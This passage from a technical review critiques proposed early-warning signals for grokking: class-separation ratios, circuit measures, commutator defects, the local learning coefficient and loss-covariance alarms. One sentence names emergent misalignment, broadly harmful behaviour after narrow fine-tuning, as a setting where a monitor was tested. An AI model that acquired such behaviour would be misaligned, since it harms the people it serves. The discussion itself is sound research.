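This progress was measured in hindsight. The five frequencies came from analysing the finished network, so someone watching the run live would not have known which to keep. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, researchers typically work out the completed mechanism and then look for it in earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also say they cannot predict when the jump will happen. A measure that looks for waves of any frequency does not need hindsight, but the one Mehendale and Chopra tried also rose in all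 seven transformers that never grokked.

### A known rule with almost no warning

Knowing the rule in advance does not guarantee an early signal either. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained plain networks to tell whether two numbers between 0 and 47 have the same parity (both even or both odd). The correct outputs form a checkerboard on a 48 × 48 grid, so they could separate the checkerboard part of the outputs from the rest at any training step, without needing a fully trained network.

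In the four runs examined, the restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau, which lasted thousands of steps. It began to fall only about 50 steps before the ordinary test loss did. The strength of the checkerboard pattern in the last hidden layer also stayed near zero until about the time of the jump.

A different experiment did reveal an earlier change. Lin and Wang copied the network at many points along the plateau, raised or lowered each copy's weight decay for 500 steps, and then continued training as before. Early in the plateau, the size of the adjustment had no consistent effect on when the copy grokked. By about 4,000 steps before test accuracy reached 90%, more weight decay consistently brought grokking forward and less delayed it. This can't serve as a live warning, because the pattern is visible only after the copies have grokked. The method also required 3,310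 copies for a single run.

### The class-separation ratio

Golwala's main proposal, the inter- to intra-class distance ratio (ILDR), requires no knowledge of the algorithm. It uses the vectors that the network produces just before its final layer for up to 1,500 held-out examples, grouped into classes by their correct answers. If φ(x) is the vector for example x and μ_c is the average vector of class c, then

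ILDR = (average of ‖μ_c − μ_c′‖² over all pairs of classes) / (average of ‖φ(x) − μ_c‖² within classes)

Suppose one class has vectors at 1 and 3 on a line, and another has vectors at 5 and 7. The class averages are 2 and 6, so the squared distance between them is 16. Each vector's squared distance from its class average is 1, so the ratio is 16 / 1 = 16. If the first class moved to 0 and 4 and the second to 4 and 8, the averages would stay the same, but each vector's squared distance from its average would rise to 4, and the ratio would fall to 16 / 4 = 4.

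The alarm goes off when the ratio first exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose this threshold on a separate run and then kept it fixed. In eight runs of multiplication modulo 97, the alarm preceded the grokking step every time, by 950 steps on average with a standard deviation of 250, while the weight-norm alarm was always late. Golwala then varied the task and the amount of training data, with one run per setting:

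| Task | Share of data used for training | Grokking step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97 | 30% | 4,400 | 400 |
| Division modulo 97 | 30% | 9,100 | 2,900 |
| Multiplication modulo 43 | 30% | 6,500 | 1,800 |
| Multiplication modulo 67 | 30% | 8,500 | 2,600 |
| Multiplication modulo 113 | 30% | 4,500 | 800 |
| Multiplication modulo 97 | 20% | 15,800 | 3,400 |
| Multiplication modulo 97 | 40% | 3,000 | −500 |
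| Multiplication modulo 97 | 50% | 3,100 | 0 |
| Combining permutations of five objects | not stated | 20,200 | 14,800 |

The lead time tends to be longer when grokking comes later, so, as Golwala acknowledges, an alarm does not show how many steps remain before grokking. The smaller differences in the table may also be noise. Two runs with the same seed and apparently identical settings grokked at steps 5,000 and 6,400, so a single run per setting is weak evidence.

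Golwala argues that the failures at 40% and 50% occurred because, with plentiful data, the vectors reorganise at the same time as the network generalises. The alarm rule is a simpler explanation. The network trained on 40% of the data grokked at step 3,000, when Golwala measured the baseline, so no alarm could have come first. In the 50% run, the alarm went off at step 3,100, the earliest step possible with measurements every 100 steps.

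The false-alarm rate is unknown because every network grokked unless Golwala intervened to slow its training.

### The missing comparison with held-out loss

Calculating the ratio requires held-out examples with known answers. Anyone who has these can also calculate the held-out loss, which measures generalisation directly and may start to fall well before accuracy reaches 95%, Golwala's threshold for grokking. The ratio is useful as a warning only if it is earlier or more reliable than the held-out loss. Golwala compares the ratio with the weight norm and a gradient-based signal, but not with the held-out loss.

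In a test of early stopping, Golwala recorded held-out accuracy 200 steps after the alarm in five runs. It was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%, when guessing would give about 1%. Accuracy was therefore already rising at or soon after the alarm, and an alarm set at, say, 5% accuracy might have gone off at nearly the same time. It would also have needed less computation, because accuracy requires only the network's answers, while calculating the ratio once took as long as 25 to 41 training steps, depending on the test.

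Theory also links the ratio closely to test error. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, prove an upper limit on the error that depends on how tightly new examples cluster. Suppose there are K classes, each with a spread of v (the average squared distance from its class average). Suppose also that each class average lies a distance m on the correct side of the boundary with every other class. Then the limit is

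test error ≤ (K − 1) / (1 + m²/v)

With 97 classes, this guarantees an error below 10% once m² is about 960 times v. The test error must therefore be low when the held-out vectors form tight, well-placed clusters, so the ratio is partly a measure of test performance.

Using training examples instead would remove the need for held-out data but make the signal harder to interpret. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) found in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* that training vectors in modular arithmetic begin to cluster by class while the network is still memorising. They also trained an image classifier with a penalty on clustering. The penalty did not reduce validation accuracy, so a network can generalise without the clustering that the ratio measures.

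In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) measured separation by how far they could randomly reduce the number of dimensions before straight boundaries could no longer separate the classes. Across three kinds of task, 5% to 50% of the total improvement in separation on test examples came before grokking began, as did 20% to 80% of the improvement on training examples. These shares include any improvement while the network was still memorising. On a set of handwritten digits that Liu and colleagues had used to demonstrate grokking, separation got worse before test accuracy rose. Chou and colleagues attribute this to the unusually large starting weights and small training set, but an alarm triggered by improving separation would not have given advance warning of that rise.

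### What the triggered interventions show

Golwala also changed the training settings as soon as the ratio alarm went off. Raising the learning rate fivefold, the weight decay threefold, or both made grokking happen 300 to 1,200 steps earlier in each of three seeds. Cuts to weight decay and the learning rate at the same point delayed or prevented grokking. Golwala considers this evidence that the ratio tracks a condition underlying generalisation.

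The experiment doesn't establish that, because it changed the learning rate and weight decay, not the separation between classes. It also lacks a control in which the same changes happen at another time. Lin and Wang's copies suggest that the moment of the alarm may not be special. In all three of their tasks, including modular addition, briefly increasing weight decay at many points in the later part of the plateau made grokking happen earlier.

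### One profile read in three orders

A measure can also miss a circuit because it describes the network's activity in the wrong terms. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, isolated this problem with 60 transformers, 20 each for multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113. For each of 512 neurons, Sivasankar averaged the activity over all questions with the same answer and listed these averages in order of answer. Sivasankar then split each list into waves and found the strongest frequency. The score is 1 if all the neurons have the same strongest frequency and close to 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

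The waves are visible when the answers are listed in discrete-logarithm order, as successive powers of one number, but look scrambled in numerical order. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 give the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. If positions are numbered from 0 and start again after 5, multiplying two answers adds their positions. The number 2 is at position 2 and 6 is at position 3, and their product, 12, equals 5 modulo 7, which is at position 5. This turns multiplication into addition, which can be computed using waves.

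Sivasankar applied the same measure to the same profiles in discrete-logarithm, natural and random order. In each of the 60 networks, the discrete-logarithm reading was the first to reach a score of 0.50, and in 59 it was also the first to stay there for 500 steps. The table gives each reading's average lead time over grokking under the 500-step rule, excluding networks in which the reading never met it.

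| Modulus | Discrete-logarithm order | Natural order | Random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1,960 | −2,311 | −2,929 |
| 97 | 1,237 | −1,327 | −1,143 |
| 113 | 405 | −2,306 | −2,300 |

The same activity in the same networks therefore gives a leading signal in one order and a lagging signal in the others. Even in the best order, the signal came before grokking in only 13 of 20 networks at modulus 113.

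Part of the advantage comes from using a fixed threshold. At modulus 97, 95% of untrained networks score below about 0.24 in discrete-logarithm order and below about 0.05 in natural order, so the discrete-logarithm reading usually starts closer to the threshold. Sivasankar therefore repeated the comparison, requiring each reading to rise by the same amount above its own untrained level. The discrete-logarithm reading still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks at every modulus, for every rise tested between 0.10 and 0.35.

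The result held less consistently in a second set of experiments, where networks learned to combine the elements of six mathematical groups. Sivasankar compared the patterns natural to each group, the counterparts of the waves, with readings in random order. When compared at equal rises, the natural patterns came first in every check on four groups and in 7 of 10 checks on a fifth. On the sixth group, the 32 rotations and reflections of a regular 16-sided polygon, they had no significant advantage in any check.

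Knowing the group was not enough, partly because the measure leaves out patterns that the networks used. For this group, it leaves out the simplest ones, such as the pattern that is +1 for every rotation and −1 for every reflection. When the measure reached its threshold, these patterns accounted for about half the strength of the networks' profiles, compared with 15% in untrained networks.

A circuit measure can therefore give early warning only of a circuit its designer already knows to look for, so it is poorly suited to abilities that nobody has anticipated. If the reading stays flat, the circuit may be missing or may have a form the measure doesn't detect. Truong and colleagues similarly warn that their wave measure suits modular addition but would need different patterns for permutations. Circuit measures are more promising for an ability whose circuit researchers have already found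 in earlier runs, but Sivasankar notes that different runs on the same task can learn different algorithms. Sivasankar has also withdrawn an earlier claim that this circuit measure predicts grokking, partly because memorisation of the training set gives earlier warning on average.

### Measures that assume no particular circuit

Some measures from information theory do not require a known algorithm. One is synergy, the information that several parts of a system carry together but not separately. For example, an observer must see both of two tossed coins to know whether they match.

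In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) measured synergy between groups of neurons in small networks learning addition modulo 97. Synergy peaked early in training when weight decay was 0.1 or 2 and the networks grokked, and stayed lower when it was 10 or 50 and they did not. But the weight decay itself may have caused the early peak, since it differed between the networks that grokked and those that did not. Clauw and colleagues call for more models and statistical tests before anyone relies on the measure.

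Measuring synergy also requires choosing a definition and a way to calculate it. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) note that researchers have proposed several definitions, some based on incompatible requirements, and that a full calculation is intractable for six or more variables. To make the problem manageable, Clauw and colleagues sorted 250 neurons into ten groups and used a simpler measure, the balance between synergy and redundancy (information that several parts share).

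de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *Two-phase perspective on deep learning dynamics*, propose tracking mutual information instead, meaning how much a layer's activity reveals about the input. In a transformer learning modular division, it rose while the network fitted its training data and then fell. The fall began at around step 5,000, when fitting ended, but test accuracy did not reach its peak until around step 100,000. Like the start of a fall in the weight norm, this marks the end of memorisation and says little about when grokking will happen.

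The value also depends on how researchers estimate it, because the mutual information between an input and a layer's exact activity can be infinite. De Mello Koch and Ghosh sort the activity into bins. Sakamoto and Sato instead add a little random noise of strength σ. They prove that the information the noisy activity keeps about the input beyond its class is at most V/(2σ²), where V is the average spread within classes after rescaling the vectors. Tight class clusters therefore keep this extra information low, so the measure may partly reflect the same change as the class-separation ratio.

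## Curvature and degeneracy of the loss landscape

The class-separation ratio needs held-out examples with known answers, but some other signals need only the training data. They describe the loss landscape, the surface formed by plotting the training loss against all the weights. Training moves a network downhill on this surface, so its shape may affect when the network groks. One measure of curvature, the commutator defect, usually rises before grokking, but it also rises in networks that never grok and gives little indication of when grokking will happen. The local learning coefficient, which measures how freely the weights can change without raising the loss, mostly changes during a transition.

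### Two updates in two orders

The commutator defect measures how much the result of two updates depends on their order. To calculate it, researchers draw two small random groups of training examples, called mini-batches A and B. They update the weights using A and then B, return to the starting weights, and update them using B and then A. The results usually differ on a curved loss surface because the first update moves the weights to a point where the slope is different. If the slope were the same everywhere, both orders would lead to the same weights.

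Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, defines the defect as

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the weights after the two orders, g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting point, and η is the size of the step. When η is small, the top of the fraction is approximately

η² ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖

where H_A and H_B are the Hessians, the matrices that describe how the slope on each batch changes in every direction. The factor η² cancels, which leaves a quantity that depends on curvature.

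The defect also depends on the size of the gradients. Suppose a network has a single weight w, now at 0, and its loss is ½(w − 1)² on batch A and ½(w − 2)² on batch B. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on A then B moves the weight to 0.1 and then 0.29, while B then A moves it to 0.2 and then 0.28. The results differ by 0.01. Dividing by the product of the two initial step lengths, 0.1 × 0.2, gives a defect of 0.5. If the losses had the same curvature but their minimums were at 0.1 and 0.2, the defect would be 5. The defect can therefore rise tenfold just because the network is closer to fitting both batches. Gradients usually shrink as a network memorises its data, so part of the rise that Xu attributes to curvature may reflect memorisation.

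Xu measures the defect on several pairs of batches and takes the median. The alarm goes off when this median first exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, which is the median of the first three measurements. Each pair requires four gradient calculations.

### Long lead times on three kinds of task

In Xu's main experiment on modular arithmetic, small transformers learned four operations modulo 97, with three runs per operation. In all 12 runs, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%.

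Xu then tried the same alarm on two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In Dyck, it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. The alarm went off before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked, by 800 to 112,000 steps, and did not go off in the twelfth. It also went off before grokking in all 15 Dyck runs that grokked, by 200 to 65,000 steps.

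Xu fitted a power law to these lead times:

lead time = C × (grokking step)^α

The exponent α was 1.27 for modular arithmetic, 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for Dyck. An exponent above 1 means the lead time grows faster than the grokking step, so the warning would come proportionally earlier in slow runs. In the slowest SCAN run, the alarm went off after less than 3% of the steps to grokking. Xu concludes that generalisation is likely to follow an alarm within a predictable window.

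### An alarm at a fixed step does almost as well

The individual SCAN runs do not support that conclusion.

| Learning rate | Alarm at step | Grokking step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3,000 | 115,000 |
| 0.00005 | 1,000 | 14,500 |
| 0.00005 | 2,000 | 27,000 |
| 0.00005 | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| 0.0001 | 700 | 6,500 |
| 0.0001 | 1,700 | 7,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 7,200 |
| 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 |
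| 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| 0.001 | 800 | 1,700 |

The alarms all fall between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking occurs anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000. Because the alarm step varies much less than the grokking step, the lead time is long whenever grokking is late.

An alarm that goes off at nearly the same step in every run also produces an exponent above 1. If the alarm always went off at step c and grokking came at step t, the lead time would be t − c. When this lead time is plotted against t on logarithmic axes, the slope, which corresponds to α, is t/(t − c) and so is always above 1. With c = 1,000, the slope is 2 at t = 2,000 and 1.01 at t = 100,000. Fitting the power law to the eleven SCAN runs with a fixed alarm at step 1,000 gives an exponent of 1.21 and explains 98.5% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale). With Xu's alarm, the exponent is 1.18 and the fit explains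 99.0%. The good fit for Xu's alarm is therefore almost no evidence that the defect predicts when grokking will happen.

The alarm tends to come later at low learning rates, as does grokking, but anyone running the training already knows the learning rate. Among the following runs with the same learning rate, the alarm did not predict which would grok sooner. Two SCAN runs with alarms at step 1,500 grokked at steps 4,000 and 16,000. Three Dyck runs with alarms at step 200 grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. In another group of three Dyck runs, the run with the earliest alarm, at step 1,000, grokked last, at step 44,000, and the run with the latest alarm, at step 13,500, grokked first, at step 29,000.

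The lead times on these two tasks also depend on Xu's strict definition of grokking, which requires high accuracy to last. In a separate analysis of six of the runs, Xu dates grokking from the first time accuracy reaches 95%. This cuts the average lead time from about 4,700 steps to 800 on Dyck and from about 5,800 to 2,000 on SCAN. Most of the original lead time in those runs was therefore the time accuracy took to settle after first reaching 95%.

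### Rising defects without grokking

In Xu's modular arithmetic experiments, the networks never generalised on two operations, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab. The defect still grew to 30 to 50 times its baseline, well above the alarm's tenfold threshold. The alarm also requires a defect above 20, which a network with 47-fold growth would reach if its baseline was at least 0.43. Xu treats a rising defect as necessary but not sufficient for grokking, and reports similar growth in networks that were trained on the other four operations without weight decay and did not generalise.

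In the networks that grokked, the defect eventually grew at least 513-fold, so a higher threshold would separate them from the networks that did not. However, the two groups look alike early in training, so a higher threshold, for example 100 times the baseline, would give fewer false alarms but a later warning.

In the SCAN and Dyck experiments, Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay. This claim is based on the fact that none of the six grokked. Xu does not report how many of them set off the alarm, so the experiments do not show whether it gives false positives.

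The alarm can also miss grokking. Xu trained networks on the four learnable modular operations at six learning rates, and they grokked at every rate. The alarm was detectable in 43 of the 72 runs, and the power law is based on those 43. At high learning rates, the defect peaked at only about 20 to 60, and grokking came so quickly that the alarm gave no useful warning.

### What happens when researchers interfere

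To test whether the defect helps cause grokking, Xu pushed the weights in the direction in which the two orders of update differ. In modular arithmetic, all 27 networks still grokked at about step 3,200, the same as without the pushes, even when the pushes were up to 500 times the size of an ordinary gradient step.

Xu also confined updates to the 16 directions in which the weights had moved most in an earlier run. None of the 12 networks then grokked, which Xu takes as evidence that movement in other directions is necessary. But confining updates to 16 random directions also prevented grokking, presumably because 16 directions are too few for a network with 290,000 weights.

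Weaker versions of the treatment look more informative. Shrinking movement outside the 16 main directions by 75% delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, while shrinking movement outside 16 random directions by the same amount changed its timing by fewer than 50 steps. However, 16 random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so this control shrinks nearly the whole gradient by the same factor. The update rule, AdamW, largely cancels such a uniform change, so the control should have had little effect anyway.

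On Dyck, one push along the same kind of direction brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500. On SCAN, a similar push prevented grokking, while grokking occurred at about step 8,500 with repeated random noise at right angles to the gradient. Xu calls this 32% faster than the fastest untreated run, but that run grokked at step 9,500, so the improvement was 11%. In the main SCAN experiment, untreated networks with the same learning rate grokked sooner, between steps 6,500 and 7,200.

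### The path through weight space

Xu's second signal, trajectory concentration, measures how close the weights' path during training is to a straight line. At regular intervals, Xu subtracts the starting weights from the current ones, then finds the single direction that accounts for the most variation in these differences. The signal is that direction's share of the variation, which would be 100% for a straight path. In modular arithmetic, the share was 68–83%, well above what a random walk would produce.

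According to Xu, this share starts to fall before grokking on Dyck and modular arithmetic, but keeps rising during and after grokking on SCAN. The evidence for a warning on the first two tasks is weak. In the Dyck run that Xu describes in detail, the share peaked at step 600, 2,300 steps before grokking under the strict definition. But test accuracy also first reached 95% at step 600, so there was no lead under the looser definition. For modular arithmetic, Xu describes the concentration in an earlier paper as increasing as grokking progresses.

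A related measure did better against controls. In modular arithmetic, Xu tracked the gap in strength between the second and third main directions of recent updates. The gap fell before grokking in all 12 runs with weight decay. It fell in only one of the 12 runs without weight decay, and that run also grokked eventually, at step 41,700. But the two groups were trained differently, so weight decay may have caused part of the fall. Xu also measures the size of the fall from an early peak to the grokking step, and someone monitoring a live run wouldn't know that step in advance.

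### An earlier forecast from oscillating loss

Researchers tried to predict grokking from the loss landscape before anyone used the commutator defect. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues noticed that the training loss often oscillated in networks that later generalised. They filtered out the slow trend in the loss over the first 400 steps and measured the strength of the remaining oscillations. These oscillations relate to the landscape because curvature affects how quickly the loss speeds up or slows down as the weights move.

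Notsawo and colleagues trained transformers on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. A chart of early oscillations across these settings resembled a chart of validation accuracy at step 10,000. This suggests a way to choose settings with little compute, but it is weak evidence that the oscillations can serve as an alarm, because the settings could have caused both patterns. They also found that high learning rates could strengthen the oscillations without leading to grokking.

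### The volume of low-loss weights

Curvature does not fully determine how flat a loss landscape is. For a single weight w, a loss of w⁴ and a constant loss both have zero curvature at w = 0, but only the constant loss is completely flat. The local learning coefficient can distinguish them because it measures how quickly the region with loss below a threshold shrinks as the threshold is lowered towards the minimum.

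Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of a local minimum. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

apart from a factor that changes only logarithmically. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For a loss of w², the weights within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. For a loss of w⁴, it is 1/4. In an ordinary bowl with d weights, it is d/2, and every completely flat direction reduces it by 1/2. A landscape with a low λ is called degenerate, and the network is simple in the sense that fewer of its weights need precise values.

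This measure comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different weights can produce the same outputs. The theory scores each region of the landscape by its free energy, approximately

F = nL + λ ln n

where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss. Regions with lower free energy are more probable. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one and a λ that is 10 lower. The simple one is more probable until n reaches about 9,100, and the complex one is more probable after that. The theory can therefore explain why the preferred solution changes abruptly.

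But this change is caused by adding data, whereas grokking happens while the data stay fixed. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the theory to decide which solution is preferable, not when training will reach it. *Patterning* (2026) describes the correspondence between the theory's probabilities and ordinary training as a hypothesis with some support, not a theorem.

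### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead start from a checkpoint and take many small, noisy steps that favour low loss, with an extra pull back towards the starting weights. If the landscape is degenerate, the loss rises little along the way. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during sampling − loss at the checkpoint)

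where β controls how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. In a simple bowl with d weights, and ignoring the extra pull, the average rise in loss is d/(2nβ), so the formula gives the correct answer of d/2.

The estimate depends on the sampler's settings. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which introduced the estimator, found that the same step size suited some networks much better than others, because the local landscape varies even within one network. A change in the estimate during training may therefore partly reflect a change in how well the sampler is working. The definition also assumes that the weights are at a local minimum, but they usually aren't in the middle of training. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, still obtained stable estimates by pulling the sampler strongly enough toward its starting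 weights.

### Before, during or after the change

One of the first experiments to track the coefficient, reported in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023), used a tiny network that stores more features than it has dimensions. Its weights form regular polygons, and training can move them suddenly from one arrangement to another. The coefficient changes during these transitions. Overall, it rises and the loss falls as the network moves from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones.

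Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient in two larger transformers, one trained on text and the other on regression problems. They divided training into stages at the plateaus in its curve and found that most stages coincided with a change in behaviour or internal structure. In the first stage, for instance, the language model learned which words tend to follow each other, and in the second it learned common longer phrases.

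The coefficient began to fall in the third stage, at about step 6,500, which hints that it could give earlier notice. The model mainly learned to use earlier text in the fourth stage, which started at about step 8,500 and included the formation of induction heads. But Hoogland and colleagues did not test whether this fall could serve as a warning. In the regression model, the coefficient fell as the model became worse at handling unusually large inputs, so a fall does not always precede a new skill. They also found the plateaus by smoothing the whole curve after training, whereas a live monitor could detect a plateau only after it began.

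During grokking, the coefficient changes in the opposite direction to the one Chen and colleagues found. Cullen and colleagues trained 100 small networks on addition modulo 53. After the networks memorised the training data, their average coefficient rose to a peak, then fell as validation accuracy climbed. This fits the free energy formula, under which the solution with the lower coefficient is preferable when two solutions have the same training loss.

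The peak came before the jump, so it could serve as an early warning, though Cullen and colleagues describe the coefficient as tracking generalisation and give no lead times for individual runs or alarm rates for networks that fail to grok. Total curvature, a simpler measure, followed almost the same path until the end of grokking, so the coefficient offered little extra notice. After that, the coefficient kept falling while total curvature started to rise.

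*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) compared possible early signals in a transformer with 405,000 weights that learned eight tasks at once. The local learning coefficient showed no distinct change before the model learned a task. The largest curvature of the loss on each hard task did change before the model learned that task, but Billa considers this signal too noisy for reliable monitoring.

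Billa prefers effective rank, which fell to a minimum before the model learned each hard task. This measure has the same weakness as Xu's alarm. It collapsed within about the first 1,000 steps on every task, so the collapse was bound to come before any skill that took several thousand steps to learn.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the coefficient is related to how long a network takes to grok. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Those whose free energy fell further tended to take less time to grok, but the relationship was weak. It could not be used to forecast grokking anyway, because calculating the fall in free energy requires the coefficient measured after grokking. Lakkapragada calculated the coefficient only for the networks that grokked, so the study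 does not show whether the coefficient also changes without grokking.

This research belongs to developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's internal structure forms during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says the field mainly aims to understand that process, and treats predicting future behaviour as a separate line of work. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to show up in the coefficient, and leave whether degeneracy causes these changes to future research. When they published their paper in 2025, they replaced "Drives" in the title with "and".

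Some researchers now use the local learning coefficient to influence what a network learns. *Patterning* changed the mix of training data to steer a network towards one of two algorithms for checking whether parentheses balance, using the algorithms' coefficients to choose between them. Like circuit measures, this method requires researchers to know about the algorithms in advance.

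## Loss fluctuations, and whether training slows down before a jump

If the loss landscape flattens around a network before a jump, the network should recover more slowly from random disturbances in training, and its losses should fluctuate more. Ecologists and climate scientists look for this effect, called critical slowing down, in the systems they study. A method published in 2026 tracks such fluctuations with little compute, using only the losses on a probe set. However, a network can jump without slowing down first, and a change in the training settings can produce the same signals when no jump is coming.

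### Losses that move together

The method records the loss on each probe example at regular intervals. From a sliding window of recent checks, it calculates a covariance matrix, whose entry for examples i and j is

C_ij = average of (ℓ_i − mean of ℓ_i)(ℓ_j − mean of ℓ_j)

Here ℓ_i is the loss on example i, and the averages run over the checks in the window. The entry is positive if the two losses tend to rise and fall together. The alarm is the spectral heat capacity, defined as the variance of the matrix's eigenvalues. The participation ratio of the same eigenvalues is roughly the number of independent patterns in which the losses vary.

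The reasoning is that a new skill affects many examples at once. Before the network can use the skill, training may already be moving the weights back and forth along a direction that affects the loss on all these examples. Their losses would then fluctuate together while the average loss stayed flat.

Suppose there are two probe examples and four checks per window:

| Window | Example | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 |
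|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | A | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Early | B | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Late | A | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Late | B | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

Each loss averages 3.0 with a variance of 0.01 in both windows, so neither example shows any change by itself. In the early window, the covariance between the two losses is zero, both eigenvalues are 0.01, the spectral heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 2. In the late window, the covariance is 0.01 and the eigenvalues are 0.02 and 0, so the spectral heat capacity rises to 0.0001 and the participation ratio falls to 1.

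The developers report early warnings in all four settings they tried, without tuning the method to any of them. These were deep linear networks (which have no activation functions, so their training is easier to analyse), grokking, the formation of induction heads in language models, and emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. But almost all the tests were on known jumps, so they provide little evidence of how often the method gives false alarms.

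### What else can set off the alarm

The formula subtracts each loss's average but not its trend, so a steady trend can raise the spectral heat capacity even if nothing fluctuates. If both losses in the example fell in equal steps from 3.15 to 2.85, the eigenvalues would be 0.025 and 0, and the spectral heat capacity would be 0.00016, higher than in the late window. Without detrending, the alarm may be detecting the start of the improvement, which an ordinary plot of the held-out loss would also show.

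Larger fluctuations can set it off too. If M is the number of probe examples, T the sum of the eigenvalues and P the participation ratio, then

spectral heat capacity = (T²/M) × (1/P − 1/M)

Doubling the size of every fluctuation quadruples the eigenvalues and so multiplies the spectral heat capacity by 16, even though the losses are no more coordinated. A monitor should therefore plot T and P separately, to show whether the fluctuations have grown or become more coordinated.

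Short windows also inflate the spectral heat capacity. With 100 examples and 20 checks, at most 19 eigenvalues can differ from zero. Even if the losses fluctuate independently with a variance of 1, the spectral heat capacity is then about 5 instead of 0. A useful threshold has to account for this baseline, which changes with the length of the window.

The developers' main concern is the choice of probe examples, because no method can detect a change in behaviour that doesn't affect its examples. They compare this to quantum chemistry, where a calculation with the wrong set of basis functions can fail to show a chemical bond breaking. A small random sample is usually enough for modular arithmetic, but not for a large language model. If a new skill affects one example in 1,000, a random probe set of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none of them.

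### When a first-order transition gives notice

Physicists divide abrupt changes into first-order transitions, in which the order parameter jumps, and second-order transitions, in which it changes continuously but has a kink or a steep edge. The method's developers argue that critical slowing down gives warning of second-order transitions but not first-order ones, because the old state in a first-order transition can stay as stable as ever until the system leaves it.

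This is true only if the system leaves early. Consider a system with two stable states, one near −1 and one near 1, and a push h towards the second:

dx/dt = −x³ + x + h

Physicists place the first-order transition at h = 0, where the two states are equally favourable. Above zero, the new state is more favourable, but a system in the old state still has to cross a barrier to reach it.

| Push h | Old state | Restoring rate | Variance (first row = 1) | Height of barrier |
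|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.082 |
| 0.35 | −0.71 | 0.53 | 3.8 | 0.0066 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.19 | 10.5 | 0.0003 |
| 0.385 | −0.58 | 0 | – | 0 |

A system that switched at h = 0 would do so without warning, but one that stayed in the old state until that state vanished would reach an ordinary fold, and its variance would rise more than tenfold as it approached the fold.

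The strength of the noise determines which of these happens. With noise of strength σ = 0.2, the average wait for a chance jump is over a million time units at h = 0 but only about 350 at h = 0.2. If h rises slowly, the system will probably jump near h = 0.2, when the variance has risen by only half. With σ = 0.05, a jump at h = 0.2 is practically impossible. Even at h = 0.35, where the variance has nearly quadrupled, the average wait is about 2,600 time units. Knowing that grokking is a first-order transition would therefore not be enough to determine whether warning signs precede it.

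### Is grokking a jump over a barrier?

*Grokking as a Phase Transition in Neural Networks* describes a first-order theory of grokking by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel. Its order parameter is the overlap between the features the network has learned and those the task requires. One stable state has almost no overlap and corresponds to memorisation, while the other has almost complete overlap and corresponds to generalisation. According to the survey, the delay before grokking grows as

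exp(ΔF / T)

where ΔF is the height of the barrier between the states and T is an effective temperature, set by the learning rate and the randomness of the updates. If ΔF/T is 10, raising the temperature by a tenth cuts the delay by a factor of about 2.5.

Something in Mehendale and Chopra's 30 transformers must have changed after memorisation before grokking became likely, so an early warning may be possible. All 30 went more than 6,000 steps after memorisation without grokking. If the barrier had stayed the same throughout training, each network would have been equally likely to grok at every step after memorisation, and some would have grokked almost at once. Even if the average wait were 21,000 steps, the chance that none of the 30 would grok within 6,000 steps would be about 1 in 5,000.

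Chance seems more likely in Manir and Rupa's plain networks, because their grokking steps varied so widely, but five runs are too few to show whether the barrier was constant. The two explanations could also combine, with weight decay gradually lowering the barrier and noise determining the exact step of the jump.

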